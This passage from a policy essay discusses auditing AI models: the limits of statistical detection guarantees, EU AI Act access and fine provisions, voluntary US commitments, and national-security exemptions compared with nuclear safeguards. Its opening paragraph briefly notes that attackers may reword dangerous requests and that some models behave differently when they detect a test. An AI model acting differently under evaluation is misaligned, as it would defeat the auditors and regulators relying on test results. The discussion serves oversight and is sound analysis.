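For a narrow question, an evaluator could define what a check should detect. It could promise a 95% chance of detecting any model that answers a given dangerous request at least once per 1,000 tries on average, which would take about 3,000 attempts. But an attacker might word the request differently, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The promise would also lapse when the developer updated the model. Brundage and colleagues sensibly want audit findings to state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

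### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal power to demand access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which allows its AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate risks to the whole EU. It may appoint independent experts, and may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

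Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the act to protect trade secrets and source code. As under ordinary safeguards agreements, the authority may receive secrets but must guard them. The act has no equivalent of Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, which sets out how the two sides should arrange a visit to protect a particular secret.

Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't say what this means in practice, so a developer could call a few days of chat access appropriate. Charnock and colleagues, who point out this gap, suggest three levels of access, from questioning the model with little background information to full white-box access with comprehensive information. They would reserve the highest level for cases such as a large jump in abilities.

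The EU also still depends on what developers report. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the act uses the amount of computing in a training run to identify models that need closer attention, but that regulators have no technical way to check that amount.

American rules are weaker for now. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which gives auditors and companies time to agree on methods, but auditors can only check what they have access to. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an auditor can't use it to force a company to hand over a document.

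### Exemptions for national security

Governments have also kept some of their own AI out of these rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a company runs them. Because of the word "exclusively", the act still covers civilian use of a system that a company sells to both an army and the public. The exemption depends on what the system is used for, so a developer can't avoid an evaluation of its commercial model by arguing that the weights would be valuable to a foreign state.

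The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has a broader exemption. It doesn't cover national defence, and a government need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the convention doesn't give outside inspectors access to check whether they do.

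Every government in the EU or party to the convention can use the AI exemptions, so they reach further than the nuclear one. Only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have a general right to keep sites away from the IAEA on national-security grounds, and they never made the promise that safeguards are meant to verify, which is not to acquire nuclear weapons. The AI exemptions are easier to defend for a missile guidance system than for software that a security service uses to watch its own citizens, because protecting people from such misuse is one of the convention's purposes.

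The exemptions will also be harder to apply than the nuclear one. The United States can list a weapons laboratory separately from a power station, but a defence ministry and a chatbot company may use the same weights with different instructions and safeguards. Evaluators who test the civilian version thoroughly will then learn a good deal about the military one. To prevent this, a government could ask the developer to limit the civilian evaluation, even though the law exempts only the military system.
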